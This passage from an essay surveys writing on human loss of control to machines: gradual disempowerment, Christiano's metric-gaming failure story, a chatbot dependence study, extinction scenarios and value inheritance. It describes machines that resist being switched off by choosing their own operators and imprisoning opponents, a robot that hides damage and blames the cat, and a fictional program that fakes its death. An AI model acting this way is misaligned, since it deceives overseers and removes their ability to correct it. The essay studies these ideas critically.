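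He also thought people had already stopped understanding the largest programs. Teams write them over many years, members leave, and eventually nobody can explain the programs' decisions. People keep using them and feel less responsible for the results. One of his examples was the secret bombing of Cambodia, when the Pentagon's computers turned true reports of air raids into false ones. Officials trusted the printouts because they came from a computer. Because people had arranged the deception, the case is evidence of misplaced trust in computers rather than of computers in control.

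Weizenbaum found it obscene even to ask, as John McCarthy had, what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. He thought a judge draws on having lived as a human being among others, not only on facts. He therefore opposed giving computers, even if they could be perfectly controlled, any task that demands wisdom or any work that depends on respect, understanding and love, such as psychotherapy.

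A defendant might disagree with Weizenbaum that computers should not replace judges. If human judges give harsher sentences to people of his race, he may prefer a computer that doesn't, whether or not it understands him. Weizenbaum's principle must be weighed against the good a machine could do, and he underestimated how often people would choose the machine.

He also opposed uses of computers with irreversible side effects that people can't fully foresee, such as automatic speech recognition, which he feared would help governments monitor telephone calls. Hundreds of millions of people now dictate messages to their phones, and the same technology makes mass eavesdropping much cheaper. His fear was reasonable, but speech recognition was so convenient that his appeal for restraint had no effect.

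### The passage by Theodore Kaczynski

The best-known description of people drifting into dependence on machines is in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor. Kaczynski posted or planted sixteen bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring twenty-three. One bomb killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop, and another badly injured the computer scientist David Gelernter. The *Washington Post* printed the manifesto in 1995 after Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. Kurzweil quoted several paragraphs in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy read them there before he learned who had written them, and he quoted them again in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.

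Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and asks whether people will keep control of them. He argues that as society gets more complex, people will let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually nobody will understand the decisions that keep the system running, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". People could therefore lose control without deliberately handing over power and without the machines seizing it. If people do keep control, he says, a tiny elite will own the large systems and no longer need other people's work. The elite might kill everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children, or look after them like domestic animals.

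His crimes don't affect whether this reasoning is sound. Most of it was familiar by 1995, and his contribution was to present rule by machines and rule by a few machine owners as two results of the same progress.

The weak point in Kaczynski's argument is his claim that people will delegate decisions to machines because the results are better. Somebody has to judge the results, and people who can do so have kept some control. A patient can't perform her own operation, but she can tell whether her knee still hurts and go to another surgeon. Kaczynski's remedy also fits his argument badly. He wanted a revolution against industrial society and accepted that many people would die if it collapsed suddenly. He thought the prospect of that same disaster would stop people from turning off the machines.

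### The argument in four steps

These writers differ about who ends up in charge, but they share most of an argument:

1. Each transfer of a decision makes sense to the person or organisation that makes it.
2. Competition punishes those who refuse.
3. People who stop making a kind of decision lose the ability to make it.
4. After enough transfers, taking the decisions back costs more than anyone will pay, even if the results have become bad.

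Step 1 can be true of each transfer on its own but false of all of them together. Suppose each of 100 companies can gain $1 million by letting a machine run it, but each company that does so destabilizes the market, which costs every company $50,000. A company that hands over control is $950,000 better off whatever the others do. But if all 100 hand over control, each gains $1 million and loses $5 million, leaving it $4 million worse off than if none had.

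Competitive pressure is strong when growth is fast, as in Moravec's forecasts, but governments can make all competitors bear the same cost. Most countries require two pilots in an airliner's cockpit, even though the autopilot does most of the flying, so an airline doesn't fall behind its competitors by complying.

There is some direct evidence for step 3. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the introduction of AI that highlights possible growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% a few months after. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. Organisations can, however, pay to keep a skill. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in case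 satellite navigation failed.

Whether step 4 is true depends on how much of the old ability remains. The Netherlands abandoned its voting computers after campaigners showed how easily someone could tamper with them. Returning to paper ballots was easy because people can still count. Running a national economy by hand after machines had redesigned it would be harder. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would have no alternative once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion machine employees. He added that almost everybody doing anything in the world, machines included, would want to stop any attempt to reverse the change, and that the machines could do so.

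### Getting what you can measure

Kaczynski never explained how people would know that the machines' decisions were better. This problem is central to Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A program can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn that way to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants.

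Suppose a police department asks a program to reduce reported burglaries. Of 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 600. One policy prevents 100 burglaries, which lowers reports to 540. Another makes reporting so tedious that victims report only 400. The second policy scores much better on the department's measure, although it prevents no burglaries.

People can spot such a trick and change the measure, and Christiano expected this to work for a while. But as the tricks get subtler, people need machines to find them, and then need a way to measure how well those machines are doing. He thought companies would eventually profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would still own the companies, but their advisers would mislead them about what their money achieved.

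People might never agree that things had gone wrong, because many really would be getting richer and the change would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano expected popular pushes for reform, most of them misdirected. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. He called this gradual loss of control "going out with a whimper", and contrasted it with a sudden breakdown in which machines that had been seeking influence all along stop obeying orders.

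In Christiano's version, people can lose control even over decisions simple enough for them to understand. Anyone who looks into the police department's policy can understand it, but the danger is that nobody does because the numbers are good. Still, human institutions have always had this problem. Schools teach to the test and companies make their accounts look better than they are, and society survives because enough people notice. His forecast depends on machines improving at exploiting measures faster than people, with their own machines, improve at fixing them.

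### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and others, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People express what they want through actions such as voting and shopping, and these systems cannot completely neglect people because they need them to run. As AI takes over work and decisions in many small steps, it removes this need, and people lose influence. The paper calls this loss *gradual disempowerment*.

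| System | What it needs from people | How the need protects them | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and customers with wages to spend | Employers have to pay, and companies make what people want | Wages fall, and companies can prosper by supplying other automated companies |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | Ideas that ruin their followers spread less well | Machines can produce and spread ideas whatever these do to people |
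| State | Taxes, officials, police and soldiers | Strikes and refusals to obey limit what rulers can do | Rulers can tax machine industries and automate offices and armies |

The state is the clearest example of this. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of the US government's revenue, mostly from wages, so the government has a strong interest in keeping people healthy and educated enough to earn. Soldiers matter even more in a crisis. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that obedient robots would have carried out.

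Countries that depend on oil revenue suggest how a state might behave if it needed its people less. Many of their rulers have conceded little power, since they can fund the government and the police without taxing anyone heavily. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that countries could also protect themselves by setting the rules before wealth from machines arrives.

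The three systems also support one another, so trouble in one can spread. People who lose their wages can vote for a share of the machines' output, but only if the state still responds to voters. It does so partly because of public opinion, which depends on culture. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to lobby the government and pay for persuasive AI-made media, which would weaken the protection people get from both the state and culture. This could happen even if every machine did what its company or ministry asked.

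In Kaczynski's account, people are trapped because they can't run the system themselves. Kulveit and his colleagues add that people have little bargaining power because the system can operate without them. So even if a country trained people to take over from the machines, those in power might have no reason to let them.

### Owners, voters and honest advisers

A critic of the paper argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans would still have income without wages, because the machines' earnings would go to their human owners. If the machines somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than half. Human customers would still decide which films and books succeeded, because they would have the money. The critic expects most people, but not everybody, to lose power, which would resemble the elite rule that Kaczynski described. The critic thinks that if engineers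 work out how to make AI do what its developers want, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Kulveit replied that someone can hold formal power without real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what they are or how the government spends them. People might likewise own the machines on paper but have little influence over what they do. Ownership and taxes also depend on the state to enforce them, so people would be relying on an institution that had just lost its main reasons to listen to them.

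Another reader objected that English kings seem to have lost their power more through violent takeover than gradually, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and others later overthrew James II. This is a fair point against Kulveit's choice of example, but it gives little comfort to owners, because those kings knew what was happening and fought, and still lost.

The critic's other main argument is that people could ask AI where a policy would lead. If AI is honest, the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies will have assistants that can warn them when a policy is about to make them lose control, and they would have every reason to listen. These leaders also deal with one another repeatedly, so cheating would have consequences later, and cooperation should be easier than in a one-time game like Cade's.

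Kulveit asked whom these assistants would serve. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. He thought that even today the people at the top often serve their institutions more than they direct them. The critic asked in reply why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't protect its citizens, since protecting them is supposed to be the state's purpose.

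The critic also tried to make the best case for the other side. Customers might prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies would stop selling those that told unwelcome truths. Governments might be unable to check each other's AI. To be sure a foreign system would keep a promise, an inspecting AI would need to see that system's code and training data, but no country would let in an inspector it hadn't inspected itself. The critic found this case more convincing than expected but still thought the outcome unlikely.

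The critic thinks people could wait and deal with the problem as it appeared, because a gradual loss of control would give them time to understand it, with powerful AI to help. This works only if the burden of reversal doesn't rise too fast. Suppose the benefit of taking a set of decisions back from machines is 2 units now and grows by 10% a year as the harm mounts, while the burden is 1 unit now and grows by 30% a year as trained people retire. Reversal is worthwhile for the first four years, but during the fifth the burden comes to exceed the benefit, even though the harm is greater than ever.

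The critic also doubts that handing over decisions to a trustworthy AI would be bad, since humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Weizenbaum would have replied that some decisions belong to people even if they make them badly. Even someone who agrees with the critic has a reason to keep the handover reversible, because people might be wrong to trust the AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their work and influence will organise, strike and vote, possibly before machines can replace them. A forecast of machine rule can therefore change what happens, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval set off by the expectation of advanced AI.

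He is surely right that society would resist subordination, and Christiano's description of badly aimed reforms doesn't adequately account for that resistance. But conflict could also speed up delegation to machines, because a government that faced riots at home or a hostile neighbour would have more reason to want police and soldiers that always obey.

### What people hand over to chatbots

Researchers have only begun to measure this. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Douglas and Duvenaud had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

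They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because a model that always chose "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

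Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, by far the most common subject.

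Some users came close to the dependence that the older writers feared, though on a small scale. They asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the text almost word for word and came back for the next message. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted in ways that didn't fit their values, such as remarking that a message they had sent "wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

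Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether people were losing the ability to decide for themselves. They also didn't count every lost skill as a loss of power, since somebody who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where she wants. The study didn't cover companies or governments, where most of the argument about dependence applies. However, Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual dependence is connected to that argument, because people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent machines. If those teams win because they are faster, and their members have stopped using their own judgement, human values could lose influence while humans still hold the jobs.

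Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. AI companies use such ratings to train their models, so a company that tried only to please its customers could end up teaching its chatbot to take over more of their decisions.

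## Human extinction and the value of a world of machines

People who lose control to machines may still live long and comfortable lives, but several early writers thought humans could also go extinct. They imagined causes ranging from mass killing to bankruptcy, and most described how it would happen in only a sentence or two. They also disagreed about how much would be lost if the machines carried on afterwards.

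### Extermination

Machines would need both a reason and the power to exterminate humanity. Good (1959) did not say why they would want to. He wrote that the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled "the problem". He probably meant what to do with people, since he had just predicted that nobody would have to work.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) responded to the suggestion that people should be ready to switch off an ultraintelligent machine's electricity. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, he argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have people ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprison or execute them.

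Good gave a plausible account of how a machine could take over, but not of how it would exterminate humanity. For most of his story, the machine only gives advice that people follow. It kills to stay switched on, and once its electricity was safe, it would no longer have that reason to kill anyone.

Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result of the singularity but didn't describe a cause. He argued that people couldn't make a superhuman machine safe by locking it up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with masters who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner could plan for ten years in about five minutes of the masters' time. However, if a master took one minute to answer a question, the prisoner would wait nearly two years for the answer, and so would have plenty of time to think but very little information.

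Vinge trusted neither confinement nor built-in rules to control a superhuman machine. He thought rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. If he was right, people might be unable to stop a superhuman machine from killing them, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, but he gave no argument that a machine would do either.

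### Conversion of the human habitat

Moravec (1992) explained in much more detail how people could disappear without anyone setting out to kill them. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he expected machines to spread through space and, as unclaimed territory ran out, to use what they already had more and more efficiently, until all the matter they occupied was storing data or computing.

He worked out how many minds this would allow. He put the number of atoms in the solar system at 10⁵⁶ and assumed that the machines could store one bit in every 100 atoms. A simulated human, with a body and surroundings, might take 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million would take 10²⁴:

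10⁵⁶ atoms ÷ 100 atoms per bit ÷ 10²⁴ bits per city = 10³⁰ cities

The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, a millionth of Moravec's total. Machines that spared it would therefore lose very little of their capacity, though by his figures the lost capacity would be enough for 10²⁴ cities.

The essay describes people who move their minds into the machines' network, where everyone has to pay for memory and computing time. It doesn't say what happens to those who stay on Earth. A human in the network would resemble someone in a diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". They would need to see data as books or treasure chests and other programs as animals or demons, and this translation would cost money. A few humans might make a living from art with a human flavour. Others could go bankrupt and vanish, or economise by deleting their simulated bodies and then replacing more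 and more of their thinking with programs bought from AIs. Moravec accepted that nobody could call the resulting minds human.

Moravec was blunter elsewhere about people who stay behind. In *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that machines in space might routinely absorb humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quotes a passage from *Robot* in which Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which, he says, died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

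This leads to extinction only if machines want what the Earth has, people can't defend it, and people can't pay for their share. The last condition is doubtful, because rising land prices make landowners rich even though they ruin tenants. A family that owned a farm could keep it and eat what it grew, as long as the machines respected ownership. The comparison with marsupials is also imperfect, since opossums crossed the land bridge in the other direction and now live as far north as Canada. Moravec told Platt that his projection was at least 50% probable, but gave no calculation for it.

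### War over whether to build the machines

Hugo de Garis expected people to go to war over whether to build vastly superhuman machines before the machines killed anyone. He called such a machine an *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect", and set out his forecast at length in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*. He predicted that "Cosmists" would see building artilects as humanity's highest purpose, and that "Terrans" would see it as an unacceptable risk to the species and attack while they still could. De Garis was trying to build artificial brains and considered himself a Cosmist, although the prospect of the war horrified him.

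De Garis thought the war he predicted would kill billions, partly because the death tolls of major wars had risen so steeply since Napoleon's time. But no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also argued that the stakes, the survival of the species, would be higher than in any earlier conflict. High stakes can also make people compromise, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Cuba in 1962.

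If a war would kill 3 billion of the world's 8 billion people but would certainly prevent the artilects, Terrans who wanted to minimise deaths should start it only if they thought the artilects had more than a 3/8, or 37.5%, chance of killing everyone. If the war had only an even chance of success, the threshold would rise to about 55%, because the war would still kill 3 billion and the artilects might then kill the other 5 billion. It is hard to be that confident about anything so speculative. But Terrans who also counted everyone who might be born in the next million years would start a war over a far smaller chance of extinction, which makes that way of counting dangerous.

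Disputes about nuclear power and cloning have led to protests and laws, not wars. A limited attack is easier to imagine than a war. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it feared Iraq would use it to make weapons, and a government might bomb a rival's computing centres for a similar reason. Even the war de Garis predicted would probably leave survivors. It would lead to extinction only if the weapons reached everyone, or if the Cosmists won and their machines killed the remaining people.

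### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy worried most that robots, engineered germs and the molecular-scale devices built with *nanotechnology* might be able to copy themselves. One self-copying device can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that individuals would need only knowledge to cause a disaster with the new technologies.

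He expected that by 2030 manufacturers could make computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described. Since he designed chips and software, he thought he might be making tools for "the technology that may replace our species". He had spent his career trying to make computers reliable, with limited success, and doubted that building these machines would go to plan.

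Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. He left out that the estimate covered the next five centuries, which implies a risk of about 7% per century.

Joy considered two other ways to escape the dangers. He thought moving into space would abandon most of humanity, and the dangers might follow the emigrants. He also thought defensive systems might be as bad as what they defended against. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for all life on Earth, but Joy thought it might attack the life it was supposed to protect. He therefore recommended *relinquishment*, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

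Joy's rejection of two alternatives doesn't make the third the only one left, because he says little about ordinary precautions such as vaccines and laboratory inspections. He also never specifies which research on intelligent machines should stop. If the danger came from powerful computers, a ban would have had to cover most of the computer industry, including his own company.

Joy's main precedent was America's decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. America recognised that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would eventually arm its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Joy called this a "shining example", but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, which might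 have exposed the programme.

Joy knew that verification would be even harder for the new technologies, because companies would use them everywhere for legitimate purposes. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code and have the courage to report violations. He accepted that this would mean companies losing some secrets and everyone losing some privacy.

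### Bans, secret laboratories and social brakes

Vinge had already rejected bans in 1993. He argued that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so large that forbidding it only ensures somebody else gets it first.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy. He shared many of Joy's fears, but thought that abandoning a whole field like nanotechnology would be impossible, since it results from thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller. He argued that trying to abandon it would also deprive cancer patients of treatments and drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

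A ban that drives research underground could still make people safer. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63% a year. If a ban leaves only 20 secret laboratories, each five times as likely to cause a disaster, the chance falls to just under 10%. Kurzweil's argument is stronger for deliberate disasters, because people who want to cause one would ignore the ban, and the laboratories it closed might have developed a vaccine.

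Kurzweil wrote that his real disagreement with Joy was over how broad relinquishment should be. He favoured a "fine-grained" version, such as a guideline against building devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying devices must get their copying instructions from a secure central computer, so that turning off the computer would stop them from multiplying. This might work for a mindless, molecule-sized device, but a robot intelligent enough to do engineering could write the instructions itself.

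Kurzweil found reassurance in computer viruses, which he said had caused less than a thousandth as much harm as the benefit from computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more intensely to self-copying threats that could kill. But programmers learned to deal with viruses by surviving thousands of them, and people could not learn that way from a disaster that killed everyone.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that the technology looked unstoppable to him because he left out governments, courts, markets and protesters. In 1974 experts had predicted about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but only around 100 existed by then. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts and regulations held them back. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million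 from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other grain.

These examples are good evidence against the idea that a technology must spread once it exists. In each case, though, people could see the product and had time to object. Farmers can dig up a field of maize, but a self-copying device that had escaped would be hard to recall. Public opposition was also much more effective at stopping power plants than weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

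### What would a world without people be worth?

In his 1970 paper, Good tried to put a value on the society of machines that might outlive people. He wrote that it would continue "in a complex and interesting manner" but would apparently be pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest. If machines couldn't be conscious, it would be a "zombie world", and he gave it a utility of zero because nobody in it would enjoy or suffer anything.

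He then compared the zombie world with human societies in which a few people had lived in luxury and most in misery. He thought the total utility of those societies was negative, so the zombie world, with a utility of zero, was preferable. For example, if 900 people have lives worth −2 each and 100 have lives worth +8 each, the total is −1,000.

The result depends on what counts as a life worth less than nothing. Most people in misery try hard to stay alive, which suggests they rate their lives more highly than Good did. His comparison also applied only while such societies stayed in that condition. If this one lost 1,000 units a year for a century and then gained 500 a year for a thousand years, its total would be +400,000, and replacing it with zombies at the start would have been a terrible mistake.

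Moravec had a broad view of what counts as conscious, so he didn't expect a world of machines to lack experience. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he wrote that, for all practical purposes, even a chess program has a consciousness, which is "pure chess". If so, a civilisation of far more capable programs would have a great deal of experience. He told Platt that competition would displace the activity of dead matter until almost everything that happened was meaningful. He therefore saw the conversion of nature into computers as an increase in life.

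Moravec also thought that people re-created in the machines' simulations would be as alive there as anywhere else. But he admitted that the machines might embellish these people or invent them entirely, and an invented person wouldn't bring a real one back to life. He told Platt, with amusement, that the machines could save space by removing redundant things that weren't important. The machines would presumably decide which parts of a human life to remove.

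If Good was right about the value of consciousness and Moravec was wrong about which machines have it, Moravec would have mistaken a world of machines that only seemed conscious for a paradise. He thought nobody could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it acted conscious and said it was. That makes such a mistake hard to rule out, or to notice even after it has happened.

Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) explains how competition might produce Good's empty world. Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs that perform better. Moravec's bankrupt humans do much the same, but Bostrom asks whether the result would still be conscious. If the most efficient arrangement of programs isn't, a brilliant and productive economy could exist without anyone to benefit from it.

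In his other scenario, the minds are still conscious but no longer have fun. Bostrom suggests that humour, art and play may have evolved partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake. If employers could test a mind's abilities directly, it wouldn't need to show off, and minds that spent all their time working could multiply faster. If two groups start out equal and the one that never plays grows 1% a year faster, it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after a thousand years.

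Bostrom presented these scenarios as possibilities that nobody could dismiss, not as forecasts. Consciousness might be inseparable from high intelligence, and enjoyment might make minds work better. But evolution does not tend to preserve things because they are good. Drexler made the same point about runaway self-copying devices, which he said might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable. Bostrom's remedy was a *singleton*, a single authority able to prevent destructive competition everywhere. It could be anything from a democratic world government to a machine. The danger is that a bad singleton might be as hard to remove as a good one.

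A world of machines could also be worse than Good's zero. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He expected superhuman machines to keep human-level minds for routine jobs. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals, while others might be very humanlike but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. If such minds suffered, a zombie world would be better than theirs.

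### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" gave researchers a term for disasters that permanently ruin the future. He defined an *existential risk* as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If such an outcome happens, it is an *existential catastrophe*. The definition doesn't mention humans, so intelligent machines from Earth can count as survivors. Many later writers speak of humanity's potential instead, which makes it less clear whether machine successors count.

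| Case | Do people die out? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Worthy successors replace people and flourish | Yes | Not by Bostrom's 2002 wording |
| People live in permanent custody | No | Usually |
| People and everything of value disappear | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, people might have died out peacefully after having fewer and fewer children, or the machines might have killed them. By Bostrom's wording, neither is an existential catastrophe if the machines then flourish. But the killing would still be the worst crime in history, so saying that something isn't an existential catastrophe is hardly a defence of it. Someone who thinks only human beings can realise humanity's potential will regard both as existential catastrophes.

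Permanent custody can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies early. Williamson's humanoids, for example, would keep people safe forever but never let them do anything new. A few centuries of comfort, as in Moravec's retirement economy, wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if people could later regain control. Earth-originating intelligence would lose much less of its potential if the custodians were conscious and had splendid lives of their own across the galaxy than if they were mindless guards, though the people in their care would be no freer.

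The third case includes Good's zombie world and Bostrom's economy with nobody in it. It could happen gradually. Bostrom called one class of existential risks "whimpers", which included evolution slowly eroding the things people value. Machines might still build throughout space and describe their happiness in great detail. From outside, this case could look exactly like the first, and no one who doubted the machines would still be alive to object.

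## Whether intelligent machines would share human goals

Whether people would be safe among superior machines, and whether the machines' world would be worth having, depends on the machines' goals. Moravec's hopeful scenarios rest on an *inheritance-of-values assumption* that machines built and taught by people will keep human values even after they become far more intelligent than people.

### What Moravec assumed

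Moravec assumed in *Robot* that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". He had already told Platt in 1995 that robots would learn everything they know from people and that their goals "will be imitations of ours". Platt reasoned that future machines will grow out of their first programs as a child grows from its parents' DNA, so they should keep many human priorities.

Moravec's scenario depends on shared values both to keep people safe during their long retirement and to make the machines their heirs after people have gone. Safety requires much more agreement than inheritance does, because a machine could share its makers' love of mathematics and still kill them. Even full agreement about values may not protect people, since those who want the same things may compete for them, as when two families with the same taste fight over a house.

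Moravec based the assumption mainly on training. *Rise of the Robots* describes robots with "conditioning modules" that reward them for working fast and keeping their batteries charged, and punish them for hitting or breaking things. Later robots would also model people's feelings. If you asked one why there were candles on the table, it might reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner.

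Another of his examples shows how this could fail. He imagined a robot that handles an object carefully to avoid angering the owner who values it. If the robot broke a vase, it could achieve that aim just as well by hiding the pieces and blaming the cat. A robot that cares about its owner and one that cares only about the punishment signal behave alike as long as the owner finds out everything.

In his 1976–78 essay, Moravec gave a different reason. He wrote that the machine society should probably preserve what people consider important "for its own benefit". However, a machine can preserve people's values without adopting them as its own goals.

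Bryson (2015), a computer scientist who writes about the ethics of AI, rejected the comparison with children. She argued that parents' wishes shape a child a little and their culture shapes it more, but that the most important influence is the child's animal heritage, which lets it share its parents' feelings and understand their experience. Children are born with the capacity to feel hungry, lonely or ashamed, and parents build on these feelings when they teach kindness. A robot given the same lessons would not have these feelings.

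Bryson did not mean this as a warning. She thought makers could determine a robot's goals completely, so building one is more like writing a novel than having a child. That fairly describes a robot whose programmers write its goals line by line, but not today's language models, which get their behaviour from training and regularly surprise the people who trained them.

The view that Bryson opposed still has supporters. Noema's *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?* calls AIs "our progeny" and treats them as reflections of human loves and hates, prejudices and generosities. It then asks how people can teach them the right values, so that they will venerate their makers and not kill them. The question matters because machines that inherit people's hatreds along with their loves would not be safe simply because they resemble people.

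### Asimov's laws

Moravec didn't rely on upbringing alone. In *The Age of Robots*, he described the laws that he wanted built into robot companies as "an elaborate analog" of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, first set out the laws in full in "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
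2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

Asimov got many of his plots from the ways these laws could go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The danger near the pool is serious enough for the third law to balance the second, so the robot runs round the pool in circles. The robot in "Liar!" (1941) can read minds and counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear, which hurts them more. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots on the planet Solaria attack visitors because their makers taught them that only people with a Solarian accent are human.

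"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is more disturbing because nothing seems to have gone wrong. Machines that manage the world economy have concluded that they must protect humanity as a whole. Because humanity would suffer without them, they quietly damage their opponents' careers. Susan Calvin, a psychologist who studies robots, is content with this, although it means that people no longer decide their own future.

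Asimov's robots mostly keep the laws as they understand them, and the trouble comes from what the laws leave open, such as how much weight to give a vague order and who is human. He invented these failures to entertain, so they aren't evidence about real machines, but Moravec expected similar trouble. He thought robot companies would have no desire to cheat but would sometimes find "creative interpretations of the laws", which people would correct during a period of tuning. Such correction would work for the robot on Mercury, because its owners can see it going in circles, but not for the Machines, because their victims don't know anything needs correcting.

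### Resistance without malice

In the 1970 *Life* article, Darrach asks what guarantee people have that machines will always consider human interests. He reports that Minsky said there was none unless people provided it, which would be hard because people can't guarantee that even their own decisions serve their interests. A self-programming computer would not need malice to override its ethical instructions. Darrach describes such an override as "computer creativity overcoming external restraints".

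The restraints are "external" because the makers have added an ethical test to a machine that has a different goal. The test is an obstacle to that goal, and a creative machine is good at getting around obstacles. A machine whose goal was already to benefit people would have no reason to remove the test. Minsky's worry therefore applies most strongly when makers leave ethics until last.

Good drew a similar lesson from his 1970 story about a machine that chooses its own operators and ends up imprisoning its opponents. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his conclusion that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians". Voters can usually remove a politician they misjudged at the next election, but nobody can remove the machine by the end of Good's story, so people would have to judge its motives correctly before then.

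Good gave no method for doing that. In 1982 he noted that philosophers had failed to solve the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them. This approach, like the proviso in his 1965 argument, works only if people can already trust the machine.

He also never said why his machine would mind being switched off. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) came closer to an explanation. Its main character, a program that spreads by breaking into computers, begins to protect itself and gather resources, and later fakes its own death to grow in secret.

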